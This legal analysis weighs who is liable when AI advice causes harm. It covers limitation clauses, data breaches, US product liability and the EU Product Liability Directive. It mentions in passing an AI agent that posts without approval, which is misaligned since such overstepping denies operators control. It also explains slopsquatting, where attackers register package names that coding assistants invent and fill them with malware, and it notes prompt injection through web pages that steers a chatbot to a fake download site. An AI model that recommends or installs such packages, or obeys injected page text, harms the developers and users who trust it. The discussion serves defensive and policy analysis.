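Businesses in California can usually agree to limit liability for ordinary carelessness. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may require a business that relies on its own standard terms to show that a limit on liability for negligence was reasonable. Courts consider factors such as the parties' bargaining power and whether the provider could have insured against the loss. A provider can defend a cap of one year's fees more easily against Meta than against a dental practice that clicked "accept". The EU's new product liability rules forbid such limits for the claims they cover.

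One wrong answer from an AI agent would rarely count as gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. A vendor that tests its agent and warns customers about errors has taken more than slight care. It would be far more likely to be found grossly negligent if it knew that the agent often posted without approval, or recommended opening databases to everyone, and kept selling it unchanged. To prove this, a customer would need the vendor's internal bug reports, and would get them only if the claim survived until the court ordered their disclosure. *HR Software Loophole* proposes that courts should more readily refuse to enforce limits on a vendor's liability on grounds of gross negligence or public policy. This would help customers of HR software, and the same reasoning could help a company whose security depended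 on a vendor's advice.

### If customers' data had left the company

Suppose the company built the agent itself, as Meta did, but outsiders copied its customers' data during those two hours. The customers would then be victims as well as the company.

The customers would sue the company, since they had given it their data. It couldn't avoid liability by blaming the engineer. In *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court found a supermarket chain not liable after an employee leaked colleagues' payroll details, but only because he did it to hurt the company over a grudge. An engineer who changes a setting to fix a technical problem is doing their job, even if they do it badly.

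To sue in an American federal court, the customers would first have to show that they had suffered real harm. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible matches for terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose files had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false flags, but the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside TransUnion, could not. People whose data was visible only to Meta employees who weren't authorized to see it would face the same obstacle.

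Claims under American law are much stronger once outsiders have the data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the group owed its employees a duty to protect the data with reasonable care, and that the economic loss rule did not block their claim. California's privacy statute also allows customers to claim at least $100 each, without proving a financial loss, if poor security lets someone steal certain unencrypted data. A breach affecting 100,000 customers could therefore cost the company $10 million.

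European law gives less weight to whether the data left the company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), unauthorised access by a company's own staff can be a data breach. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems, although it did not find that outsiders had obtained them. A company must use appropriate security measures and generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company has these duties whether its engineer followed advice from a colleague, a manual or a chatbot.

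People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the company has to prove its security was appropriate. In *GP v juris* (2024), a company blamed an employee who had allegedly ignored its instructions. The court held that this did not clear the company, because it has to make sure its staff follow its instructions. Clayton's point about the engineer's missing checks would be no better a defence.

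If the company had bought the agent, it could pay the customers and then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the cap would apply to that claim too. The GDPR may not help either. It lets a company that has paid full compensation recover part of it from others involved in the same processing of personal data, but a vendor whose agent only answered a technical question may never have handled the customers' data.

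This concentrates the loss on the deployer, and some AI experts think it belongs there. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and can revise their ratings. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but they also gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks.

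Some wrote that deployers should be the first held responsible for privacy and security. One, who had worked for a deployer, argued that deployers choose the vendors, set access controls and decide how long to keep data, so responsibility "should track control over exposure". Another called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for security holes, because the weakness lies in the whole system around the model, which the deployer has to manage.

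The experts rated who should deal with a risk, not who should pay when it causes harm. Saeri and colleagues say their data can't settle how to hold each party accountable. The security category also mainly concerned attacks on AI systems, not bad advice from them. Still, the argument about control fits the Meta incident. A wrong forum answer exposed data only because Meta's systems let one employee's change give the wrong people access. The argument fits a small business less well, since it may have bought the AI tool because it didn't know how to set access controls.

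### If the adviser had been a paid security product

Finally, suppose the adviser that recommended the dangerous setting was an AI security assistant that the company had paid for and the vendor had advertised as an expert in access controls.

Under section 299A of the Second Restatement, someone who practises a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, which is a higher standard than ordinary care. A security consultant who advises a client to open a database to all staff can't defend the advice by showing that a sensible amateur might have given it. If courts treated the AI assistant in the same way, Meta's comparison with a human would work against the vendor, because the assistant's advice would be compared with that of a competent security consultant.

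Courts disagree about whether computer consultants count as professionals. In an English case described in SCL's *Duty to Advise and Warn*, a consultant who had recommended an unsuitable computer system accepted that he had to meet the standard of management consultants claiming that expertise. New York doesn't recognise professional malpractice by computer consultants, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The court upheld the dismissal of a malpractice claim by the diet company Atkins Nutritionals, which had sued Ernst & Young over the choice of a computer system. The client can still sue for breach of contract.

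Primerus' *IT/Computer Malpractice*, a lawyers' commentary, describes a middle position in which firms that provide backup or internet security need only show ordinary reasonable care. Whether an adviser counts as a "professional" also affects which claims the client can bring. Several states exempt professional negligence from the economic loss rule, so a professional's client may be able to sue in negligence, while a technician's client can sue only under the contract.

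Section 552 offers a way around this dispute because it doesn't require a business that sells information to belong to a profession. The Pennsylvania case *Bilt-Rite*, also on FindLaw, discusses an exception to the economic loss rule for defendants who are "in the business of supplying information for the guidance of others". The state's supreme court later let a building contractor sue an architect over faulty plans, although they had no contract. A product built to tell administrators which settings are safe seems to fit that exception better than a general chatbot. The vendor would reply that it sells software and that the advice is incidental.

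The customer's reliance would also be easier to justify. A footer warning that a general assistant can make mistakes is believable, and gives an engineer a reason to test its answer. The same footer is less persuasive on a product advertised to find and fix dangerous settings, because the customer paid for it to check them. But in the English case, the court recognised that a buyer's knowledge of computing could limit how far the buyer was entitled to rely on the consultant. Meta's security engineers would therefore have a weaker claim than the dental practice, even if both had bought the same product and followed the same advice.

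Winning this argument wouldn't remove the cap. To get past it, a customer might need to show gross negligence, judging by a dispute over a security product that involved no advice. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, including many at Delta Air Lines, which says it lost about $500 million. Delta sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge let its gross negligence claim proceed. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on a single computer. A vendor that had never tried its AI security assistant's recommended settings on a test system could face much the same accusation.

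## Software packages that AI coding tools invent

Meta's engineer could probably have tested the agent's advice somewhere it could do no harm. Some coding advice is riskier to test because trying it means running a stranger's code.

A *package* is a bundle of ready-made code for a common job, such as reading PDF files. Programmers download packages from a *registry*, a public catalogue for one programming language. A nonprofit foundation runs Python's registry, PyPI, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub owns JavaScript's, npm. When a programmer types "pip install" or "npm install" followed by a package's name, the computer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. The package can run its own code during installation.

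A language model writes package names by predicting likely text, so it can produce a plausible name that nobody has used. One example is "react-codeshift", which blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Installing a package that doesn't exist fails, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and the registries don't review a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can ask a model coding questions, collect the names it invents, upload malware under them, and wait for a developer to receive the same suggestion. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* credits to the security researcher Seth Larson.

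Bar Lanyado, another security researcher, tested how far an invented name could spread. Models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which is the name of a real command but not of the package that contains it. In early 2024 Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and another called "blabladsa123" to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. A research project at the Chinese company Alibaba included the package in its installation instructions. The count doesn't show how many people got the name from a chatbot, because some may have guessed it from the command, and one company's automated system can download a package many times.

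### How often models invent names

The largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It tested 16 models on programming questions in Python and JavaScript, some from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and some based on descriptions of popular packages. The researchers compared the packages named in 576,000 code samples with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to invented packages. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for models that anyone can download.

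Many of the errors were repeatable, which makes them more useful to an attacker. When the researchers ran 500 of the affected prompts ten more times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did.

These rates are now out of date, but people still quote them. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) used the old 19.7% average as a headline in August 2026. In April 2026, Churilov repeated the experiment for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), using the same prompts and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and that between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package.

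The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%, so the leading models had barely improved. The main change was that DeepSeek's downloadable model did about as well as its commercial rivals. All five models also had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies.

Churilov tested the models without tools for looking up packages, and all five predate the leading models of December 2026, so a developer using a current assistant with web search may face a lower risk. The risk may be much higher for someone running a small free model on a laptop. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them tiny.

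### Whether criminals have used them

Criminals have shown less interest than the early warnings suggested. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's test, about 1%, within six months. Someone uploaded malware under at least one of them, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the other packages. The list of 104 shared names had been public by accident for those six months, but people registered names from it no faster than comparable unpublished ones.

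Two larger campaigns may have exploited invented names. The security firm Koi found 126 malicious npm packages, with more than 86,000 downloads, in a campaign that began in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attackers chose names to exploit those invented by AI, but this doesn't show that any victim had followed an AI's advice. In August 2026 a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) thought the names of nearly 800 more packages were either invented by AI or random. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes the same names as combinations of recurring terms and doesn't mention AI.

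In the clearest account of a near miss, which Churchill reports second-hand, a coding assistant recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. An attacker had already filled the package with malicious code. The firm requires staff to check every package that an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old with almost no downloads. As of early December 2026, no published case had confirmed a loss from installing a package that an AI had invented.

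### Three kinds of defect

Suppose the first confirmed victim is the small firm that makes the dental practice's appointment software. One of its developers asks a coding assistant how to export appointments as a PDF. The assistant suggests a package with a made-up name, which an attacker registered four days ago. The developer installs the package, and malware in it copies the firm's passwords. The firm sues the assistant's maker under American product liability law, which divides defects into three kinds.

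A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it was careful, so the firm would like to claim one, arguing that nobody intended the assistant to invent packages. But every customer uses the same model, and a name that appears ten times out of ten looks like a result of how the maker built it. A court would probably treat even a one-off invention as a question of design, since no single copy of the model was faulty.

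A *warning defect* exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't cover the risk that a criminal may own the suggested name. Showing beside the command that a new account published the package four days ago would be far more useful. The firm would also have to prove that a better warning would have changed what its developer did.

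Under the 1998 restatement, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Courts usually decide this with a *risk-utility test*, weighing the added safety against the added cost and any loss of usefulness. States differ on who has to prove what. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

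### An assistant that looks packages up

The firm's alternative design would be an assistant that looks up each package's existence, age and publisher before suggesting an installation.

Checking only that a package name exists in the registry would achieve little. It would catch invented names that nobody had registered, but the attack begins when somebody registers one, and the name then passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues reject simple comparison with a registry's list for this reason.

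The package's age is better evidence. It would have exposed the four-day-old package in the example, as it did at Softjourn. An attacker can defeat this check by registering a name and waiting, but that delays the attack and gives the registry time to find the malware. An old package can also be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, points out that a model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDFs may suggest "tabula" instead of the correct package, "tabula-py". A package named "tabula" exists, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

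The assistant could catch some of these cases by checking whether the publisher's account has published anything else and whether the package's description fits the task. These checks would flag "tabula" and many throwaway accounts, but not an established publisher's account that an attacker had taken over.

On average, 2.7% of the answers in Churilov's test contained an invented name, and malware is known to have been published later under one invented name in 2,282. If all the names were equally common, about one answer in 86,000 would name a malicious package. Assuming that one developer in ten would install it and that the average loss would be $20,000, a rough estimate of the expected loss is 2.3 cents per answer.

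The lookup costs almost nothing, because registries don't charge for such queries. Churilov made 14,821 of them without a server error. False alarms cost more. If one answer in a hundred triggered a needless warning, and each warning took 30 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, false alarms would cost half a cent per answer.

On these figures the checks are worth adding, but that conclusion is uncertain. The estimated loss is too high in one respect, because the malicious package was available for only part of the six months, but the packages that Churilov didn't inspect could make it too low. If the true loss were a tenth of the estimate, the warnings would cost more than they saved. The assistant's maker could fix that by warning only when several signs coincide, such as a new package from a new account. A court should find it hard to excuse a maker whose assistant makes no checks.

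The firm should not argue that the maker should have retrained the model. Spracklen and colleagues cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7% by retraining it, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51% to 25%. A maker could easily defend refusing to accept that loss. Giving the models relevant information before they answered was less damaging, and it reduced the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in the 2026 test of defences. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names as the model writes them, but a filter that trusts the registry would accept a name once an attacker had registered it.

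Causation should be easier to prove here than in many AI cases. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate, and would replace causation inquiries with strict or no-fault schemes. But as with a fake download link, a saved conversation would settle much of the causation question, and the registry's records would show how old the package was that day.

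### Whether advice can be a product

The maker would first object that its assistant supplied information, and that product liability law doesn't cover information. Its best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom case. The poisoned readers also argued that the guide was a defective product. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The judges worried that people would hesitate to share ideas if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been.

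The firm would rely on *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), in which the same court treated a flight chart as a product. An airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone aboard. Jeppesen had turned accurate government data into a chart with two views of the approach. The views were the same size, but one covered five times the distance of the other, which could mislead a pilot. The court upheld a finding that the chart was defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it held Jeppesen liable even for an error in the government's data, partly because the company could have detected it.

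The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it failed to do what its makers had designed it to do.

An installation command is closer to the chart because a developer uses it as a tool and runs it exactly as written. The assistant's comparison of two ways to make a PDF is closer to the book. The maker could argue that Jeppesen printed one chart for every pilot and could inspect it before sale, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time. That is a fair reason not to expect perfect answers, but it doesn't justify leaving out a lookup that the maker can build once and the assistant can run whenever it names a package.

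### What *Garcia* decided

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims came from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

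Judge Conway contrasted two earlier cases. In the first, a mother blamed the violent content of the video game Mortal Kombat for her son's death, and a court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product. In the second, a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed a defect in Lyft's ride-hailing app, and a Florida court held that the app was a product. Judge Conway likened Garcia's claims to those in the Lyft case because the harmful conversations were possible only through the alleged design defects.

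The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also did not find the app defective, because she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Reports often overstated the ruling. Some headlines announced that chatbots had no free-speech rights, and a Politico writer, according to Rinkerman, called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. The case therefore produced no verdict or appeal decision, and other courts are free to disagree with her ruling.

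The appointment-software firm could use the ruling by basing its claim on the missing lookup, which is a matter of the app's design, rather than on the false sentence recommending the package. The maker would answer that the harm would not have happened without the sentence. Judge Conway's reasoning favours the firm on this point, because she allowed the claim about the app's design even though Garcia's son was also harmed through words.

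### Losses that are only financial

Even if the firm won every argument so far, the economic loss rule could still prevent it from recovering anything. The Supreme Court adopted the products version of this rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines had damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships couldn't recover their repair costs or lost income in tort. Most states have a similar rule, which generally requires a claimant to show injury to a person or damage to property other than the product. *Garcia* concerned a death, so the rule was no obstacle there.

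The economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses, is a serious obstacle to a claim over stolen passwords. The firm still has its passwords but has lost staff time, fees to a security company and perhaps some customers. If the malware had ruined a computer, the firm could claim for the computer and the resulting losses. Deleted files are harder to classify. In a 2003 insurance dispute involving America Online, a federal appeals court held that software and data were not tangible property. A court could apply the same reasoning to product claims, although the EU's new product rules cover some destroyed data.

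In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's supreme court limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases. If a firm persuades a Florida court to treat a coding assistant as a product, the rule therefore applies and may defeat the firm's claim. If the court treats the assistant as a service, the firm avoids the rule but has to prove carelessness and a duty of care.

For a purely financial loss, negligent misrepresentation or breach of contract is usually a better claim than product liability, which becomes more useful as the harm becomes more physical.

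### What each party could do

| Party | Most useful precaution | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to express doubt about obscure packages | Names that the model confidently gets wrong |
| Coding-tool maker | Check the package's age and publisher before suggesting it | Patient attackers and hijacked accounts |
| Registry | Reserve names that several models invent | Rarer inventions |
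| Developer's employer | Block new packages until somebody approves them | Malware in older packages |

The coding-tool maker has the best opportunity to catch an invented package, because its software handles the developer's request, the suggested name and the registry's response at once. The model provider can reduce errors in every tool built on its model, but it may not know whether a particular tool already checks packages.

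Under the law as Judge Conway applied it, a component supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helped to build the component into the product and the combination was defective. She allowed Garcia's claim against Google to proceed on this basis. A provider that only sells access to a general model could argue that the model was suitable for many uses and that the tool maker left out the lookup. A provider that helped to design the coding tool would have a weaker defence.

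Both companies have had notice of the danger. Lanyado published the test in March 2024. Spracklen and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four promised to consider them for future models.

Registries can block the most dangerous names by reserving them. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early list of invented names shared across models. The team replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration. Reserving 41 names would inconvenience almost nobody. Blocking the 205,474 different names that Spracklen and colleagues collected would be much harder, since 81% of them appeared in only one model's output and some would suit legitimate new projects.

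Scanning for malware is even harder. In the campaign Koi uncovered, the packages downloaded their malicious code from the attacker's own server during installation, so the files on npm could look clean. In the August 2026 campaign, the attackers spread hundreds of packages across many accounts, and Sonatype notes that npm might have to find and remove each one separately.

Registries are unlikely to owe damages, however. Section 230 probably protects them from liability for malicious code that somebody else uploaded. A claimant might cite *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), in which a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery sold by an outside merchant. But Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken a share of the price, while PyPI and npm distribute public packages for free. Liability for every bad upload could shut down a free service that most programmers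 depend on. A narrower duty to act on reports would be easier to justify. Even that duty would require changes at npm, because Churilov found that its security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders.

Developers can't be expected to spot every invented name, because 54 of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. But developers can check a package's age and publisher, and a professional who doesn't should expect a court to reduce the damages. The employer can take a more reliable precaution, since some installation tools can block any package younger than a chosen number of days. This one setting protects every developer in the company, including from new malware unrelated to AI. A small firm may not know the setting exists, which is a reason for the coding tool to suggest it.

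### Customers of the finished software

The malicious package might also go out with the next update of the appointment software. Hundreds of dental practices would install the update, and the malware would copy their patients' records. The practices did not choose the coding assistant and could not have examined the package.

The practices would claim against the firm that sold them the software. A manufacturer is generally liable for defective parts in its product, whoever supplied them, and the firm can't avoid that liability by saying that an AI recommended this one. But the practices' clean-up costs are financial losses, so to recover them they would probably have to rely on their contracts, which may cap the firm's liability. The patients have no contract with the firm, but they could sue it or the practices for failing to protect their data, as the employees did in *Dittman v. UPMC*,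 though not every state would allow it.

The firm would have little recourse. The attacker has disappeared and the registry is probably immune. If the coding assistant costs $30 a month and its terms limit liability to a year's fees, the firm could recover at most $360 under the contract. A small firm facing claims from hundreds of practices might go bankrupt, leaving the practices and patients with the loss.

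That cap wouldn't bind the practices or the patients, because they never agreed to it. They could sue the assistant's maker directly, but they would have to show that it owed a duty to people who had never used its product, and the economic loss rule would apply to them too. They would have a much stronger case if the software controlled a medical device and the malware injured somebody. American product law has long protected bystanders from physical injury, so neither the cap nor the economic loss rule would block an injured patient's claim against the assistant's maker, but the patient would still have to prove that the assistant was a defective product.

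## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislators have settled whether an AI tool is a product, a question on which American courts still disagree. Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software among the products whose makers are liable for defects without proof of fault. Recital 13 adds that this covers AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. (Recitals explain an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they aren't rules themselves.) Free chatbots are covered too, because Article 4 includes any product a business supplies "in return for payment or free of charge".

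The directive covers only a few kinds of loss and may not cover bad advice, so it helps hacked users less than it seems to. But its rules for dividing a loss are unusually clear and favour the victim.

### When the directive applies

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those marketed after 9 December, but the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

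The 27 member states have until 9 December to pass national laws that put the directive into effect, a step known as transposition. Northern Ireland has to do the same. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national law around New Year 2026, but in June only about a third of the states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Some states will probably be late, so a victim should first check whether their country has a law in force. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer can't rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. If a state is late, its judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim might have a claim against the state.

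Existing chatbots raise a different problem. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs products that were already on the market, and it is unclear how that applies to an online service that a company launched in 2023 and has changed many times since. Recital 40 treats a "substantially modified" product as newly supplied on the date of the change. Unless product-safety law sets another test, Article 4(18) requires two things of a substantial change:

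1. it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee; and
2. it creates a hazard, changes its nature or increases the risk.

Giving a chatbot live web search could qualify, because it exposes users to malicious pages that were not in the training data. An update that only makes answers more accurate probably wouldn't, so a chatbot could receive such updates every month and remain under the old rules.

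### Whether the tool is defective

Suppose the woman in Munich who wanted PDFgear had asked her browser's chatbot for it, and the browser company had built that chatbot on another firm's model. Suppose also that the chatbot had linked to the fake site and the program she downloaded had deleted her files. Germany has put the directive into effect, and the chatbot is new enough for it to apply.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 30, the expectations that count are those of the public at large, not those of the particular victim. The browser company would argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. The woman would answer that people may expect an occasional wrong date in a history answer, but not a link to malware when they ask for a well-known program.

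Several of the factors in Article 7 help her. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes mistakes made through lack of concentration. Opening a chatbot's download link without studying the address is easily foreseeable. Under the same recital, a maker can't remedy a defect with a warning, so a notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't be enough. Under recital 32, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

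Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements. These mostly concern weaknesses in the product itself, and a chatbot that repeats a bad link may have no such weakness. The requirements are more relevant if the attacker used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page that made the chatbot recommend the fake site. The attacker has then exploited a vulnerability in the chatbot, which recital 32 recognises as a possible defect.

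A paid security assistant would face a stricter test than a general chatbot. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7(2)(i) requires the court to consider whether it failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. When an assistant sold to identify dangerous downloads misses one, its failure is similar to a smoke alarm not sounding during a fire.

Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the woman couldn't win just by showing that a rival chatbot gives fewer malicious links. She could still use the comparison as evidence of what people have come to expect.

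### Which companies are liable

The browser company is the manufacturer of the browser and its chatbot. Under Article 4(10), a company that puts its own name on someone else's product is also a manufacturer, so the browser company would still be one if it sold another firm's assistant under its own brand.

A model that the browser contacts over the internet is a component, because Article 4 defines components to include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Under Article 8(1)(b), the model provider is liable if its component was defective and made the browser defective. It has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the fault lay in the browser's design or in the browser company's instructions. The model provider would argue that it sold a general text generator and that the browser company chose to show links without checking them. That defence is weaker if the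 provider also supplied the web search that found the page.

A third company could be liable if it substantially modified the chatbot outside the original maker's control and then supplied it to others. Retraining a general model to give security advice, or removing its link filter, might count as a substantial modification. Under Article 11(1)(g), that company escapes liability if it proves the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

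Article 8 also lets victims sue the importer of a foreign product or the maker's authorised representative in the EU, which matters because many AI companies are American. Sellers further down the chain are liable only if a victim asks them to name a responsible business in the EU or their own supplier and they fail to do so within a month.

An online marketplace can be liable in the same way as those sellers, but only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied it. An app store that sold a fake PDFgear with its own badge of approval might meet these conditions, but a search engine that only linked to the page would not. Hosts of ordinary web pages or shared chats keep the Digital Services Act's conditional exemption from liability.

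Article 2(2) exempts volunteers who publish free, open-source software outside any business, such as hobbyists who release a small model or package. A company that builds a hobbyist's model into its product is liable for the model's defects (recital 15).

### Proof and defences

The woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The browser company holds most of the evidence, and courts in continental Europe have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones. Article 9 requires the company to hand over relevant evidence once she has made her claim plausible. A saved chat and an infected laptop should be enough for that. She could ask for the record of the answer, the result of any link check and earlier complaints about the same site. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The company can also request evidence from her,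 such as her browsing history.

Article 10 then lets the court presume facts she can't easily prove. It must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was told to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A link to malware is a less obvious malfunction, since the chatbot still found a page and recommended it, as it normally does.

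A broader presumption applies if proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity. The woman then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This would help her if the company argued that nobody could reconstruct why the model chose that link. Once she has established the defect, the court also presumes causation under Article 10(3) if the damage is typical of that defect, and malware is a typical result of an unchecked download link. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

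Under Article 11, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product reached the market. This defence was easier to use when makers lost control of a product once it left the factory. The browser company can't use it for software that it still controls and updates, even if the attacker built the fake site long after the browser's release.

The company might instead use the *development-risk defence*, which protects a maker if even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. It could argue that no detection service had yet listed the site. But the defence depends on whether the browser's defect could have been discovered, and if the browser made no checks at all, anyone testing it could have found that out. If it made good checks that missed a page published an hour earlier, the company would do better to argue that the browser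 wasn't defective. Article 18 allows states to restrict the defence for some types of product.

The woman has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### How the directive divides the loss

If both companies are liable, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several, and Article 14 lets the company that pays compensation seek reimbursement from the other.

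Under Article 13(1), a company's liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a security vulnerability. The woman still has to prove that the defect caused her loss, but once she has, the company can't reduce what it owes her by blaming a hacker who may never be found. In English and American negligence cases, by contrast, the hacker's crime can lead to a long dispute about whether the company is responsible at all.

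The user's own carelessness can reduce or even eliminate her award under Article 13(2). Recital 55 gives the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update. Her click may have been a foreseeable lapse, which wouldn't stop the chatbot from being defective, but a court might still reduce her award if the web address was plainly wrong.

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit a company's liability to the injured person. The $100 limit in OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive.

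Suppose a data-recovery firm charges €2,000 to restore the woman's files, and the court puts 20% of the blame on her. She can collect €1,600 from the browser company, however much the attacker was to blame. If the two companies are equally responsible, the browser company can try to recover €800 from the model provider. A contract between them may still affect that claim, because Article 15 protects only the injured person. Article 12(2) expressly allows a manufacturer to waive by contract its right to recover from a small software firm whose component it uses. Larger firms would have to rely on national law to enforce similar terms.

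### Three losses from one download

These rules help only if the directive covers the type of loss. Suppose the same malware deleted the woman's family photographs, moved €9,000 out of her bank account and copied her employer's customer database, which she could open from her laptop.

| Loss | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photographs, deleted | Probably | Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes |
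| €9,000, stolen from her account | Almost certainly not | Article 6 doesn't include pure economic loss, and recital 24 excludes it as a ground for liability |
| Employer's database, copied | No | Companies can't claim, and the data was neither private nor destroyed |

Legislators had losses like the photographs in mind, since recital 20 mentions files deleted from a hard drive. Ransomware that encrypted them would count as corruption. The woman can claim the cost of recovering them, but if she had a free backup she may have no financial loss. If they can't be recovered, a court has to value files with no market price. Article 6(2) allows compensation for distress only as far as national law does, so the amount could be small. If the malware had copied the photographs without deleting them, Article 6(1)(c) wouldn't apply, because recital 20 distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data.

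The stolen money would be harder to claim. Even if money counts as property under the directive, the thief has neither damaged nor destroyed it, and under recital 24 pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The cryptocurrency trader would have the same difficulty, since the stolen tokens still exist in another wallet. The woman also couldn't add the €9,000 to her claim for the photographs, because Article 6(2) covers financial losses that result from the covered damage, and the theft didn't result from the deletion. If the theft left her with a medically recognised psychological illness, she could claim for the illness, including therapy and lost earnings, but not for the money.

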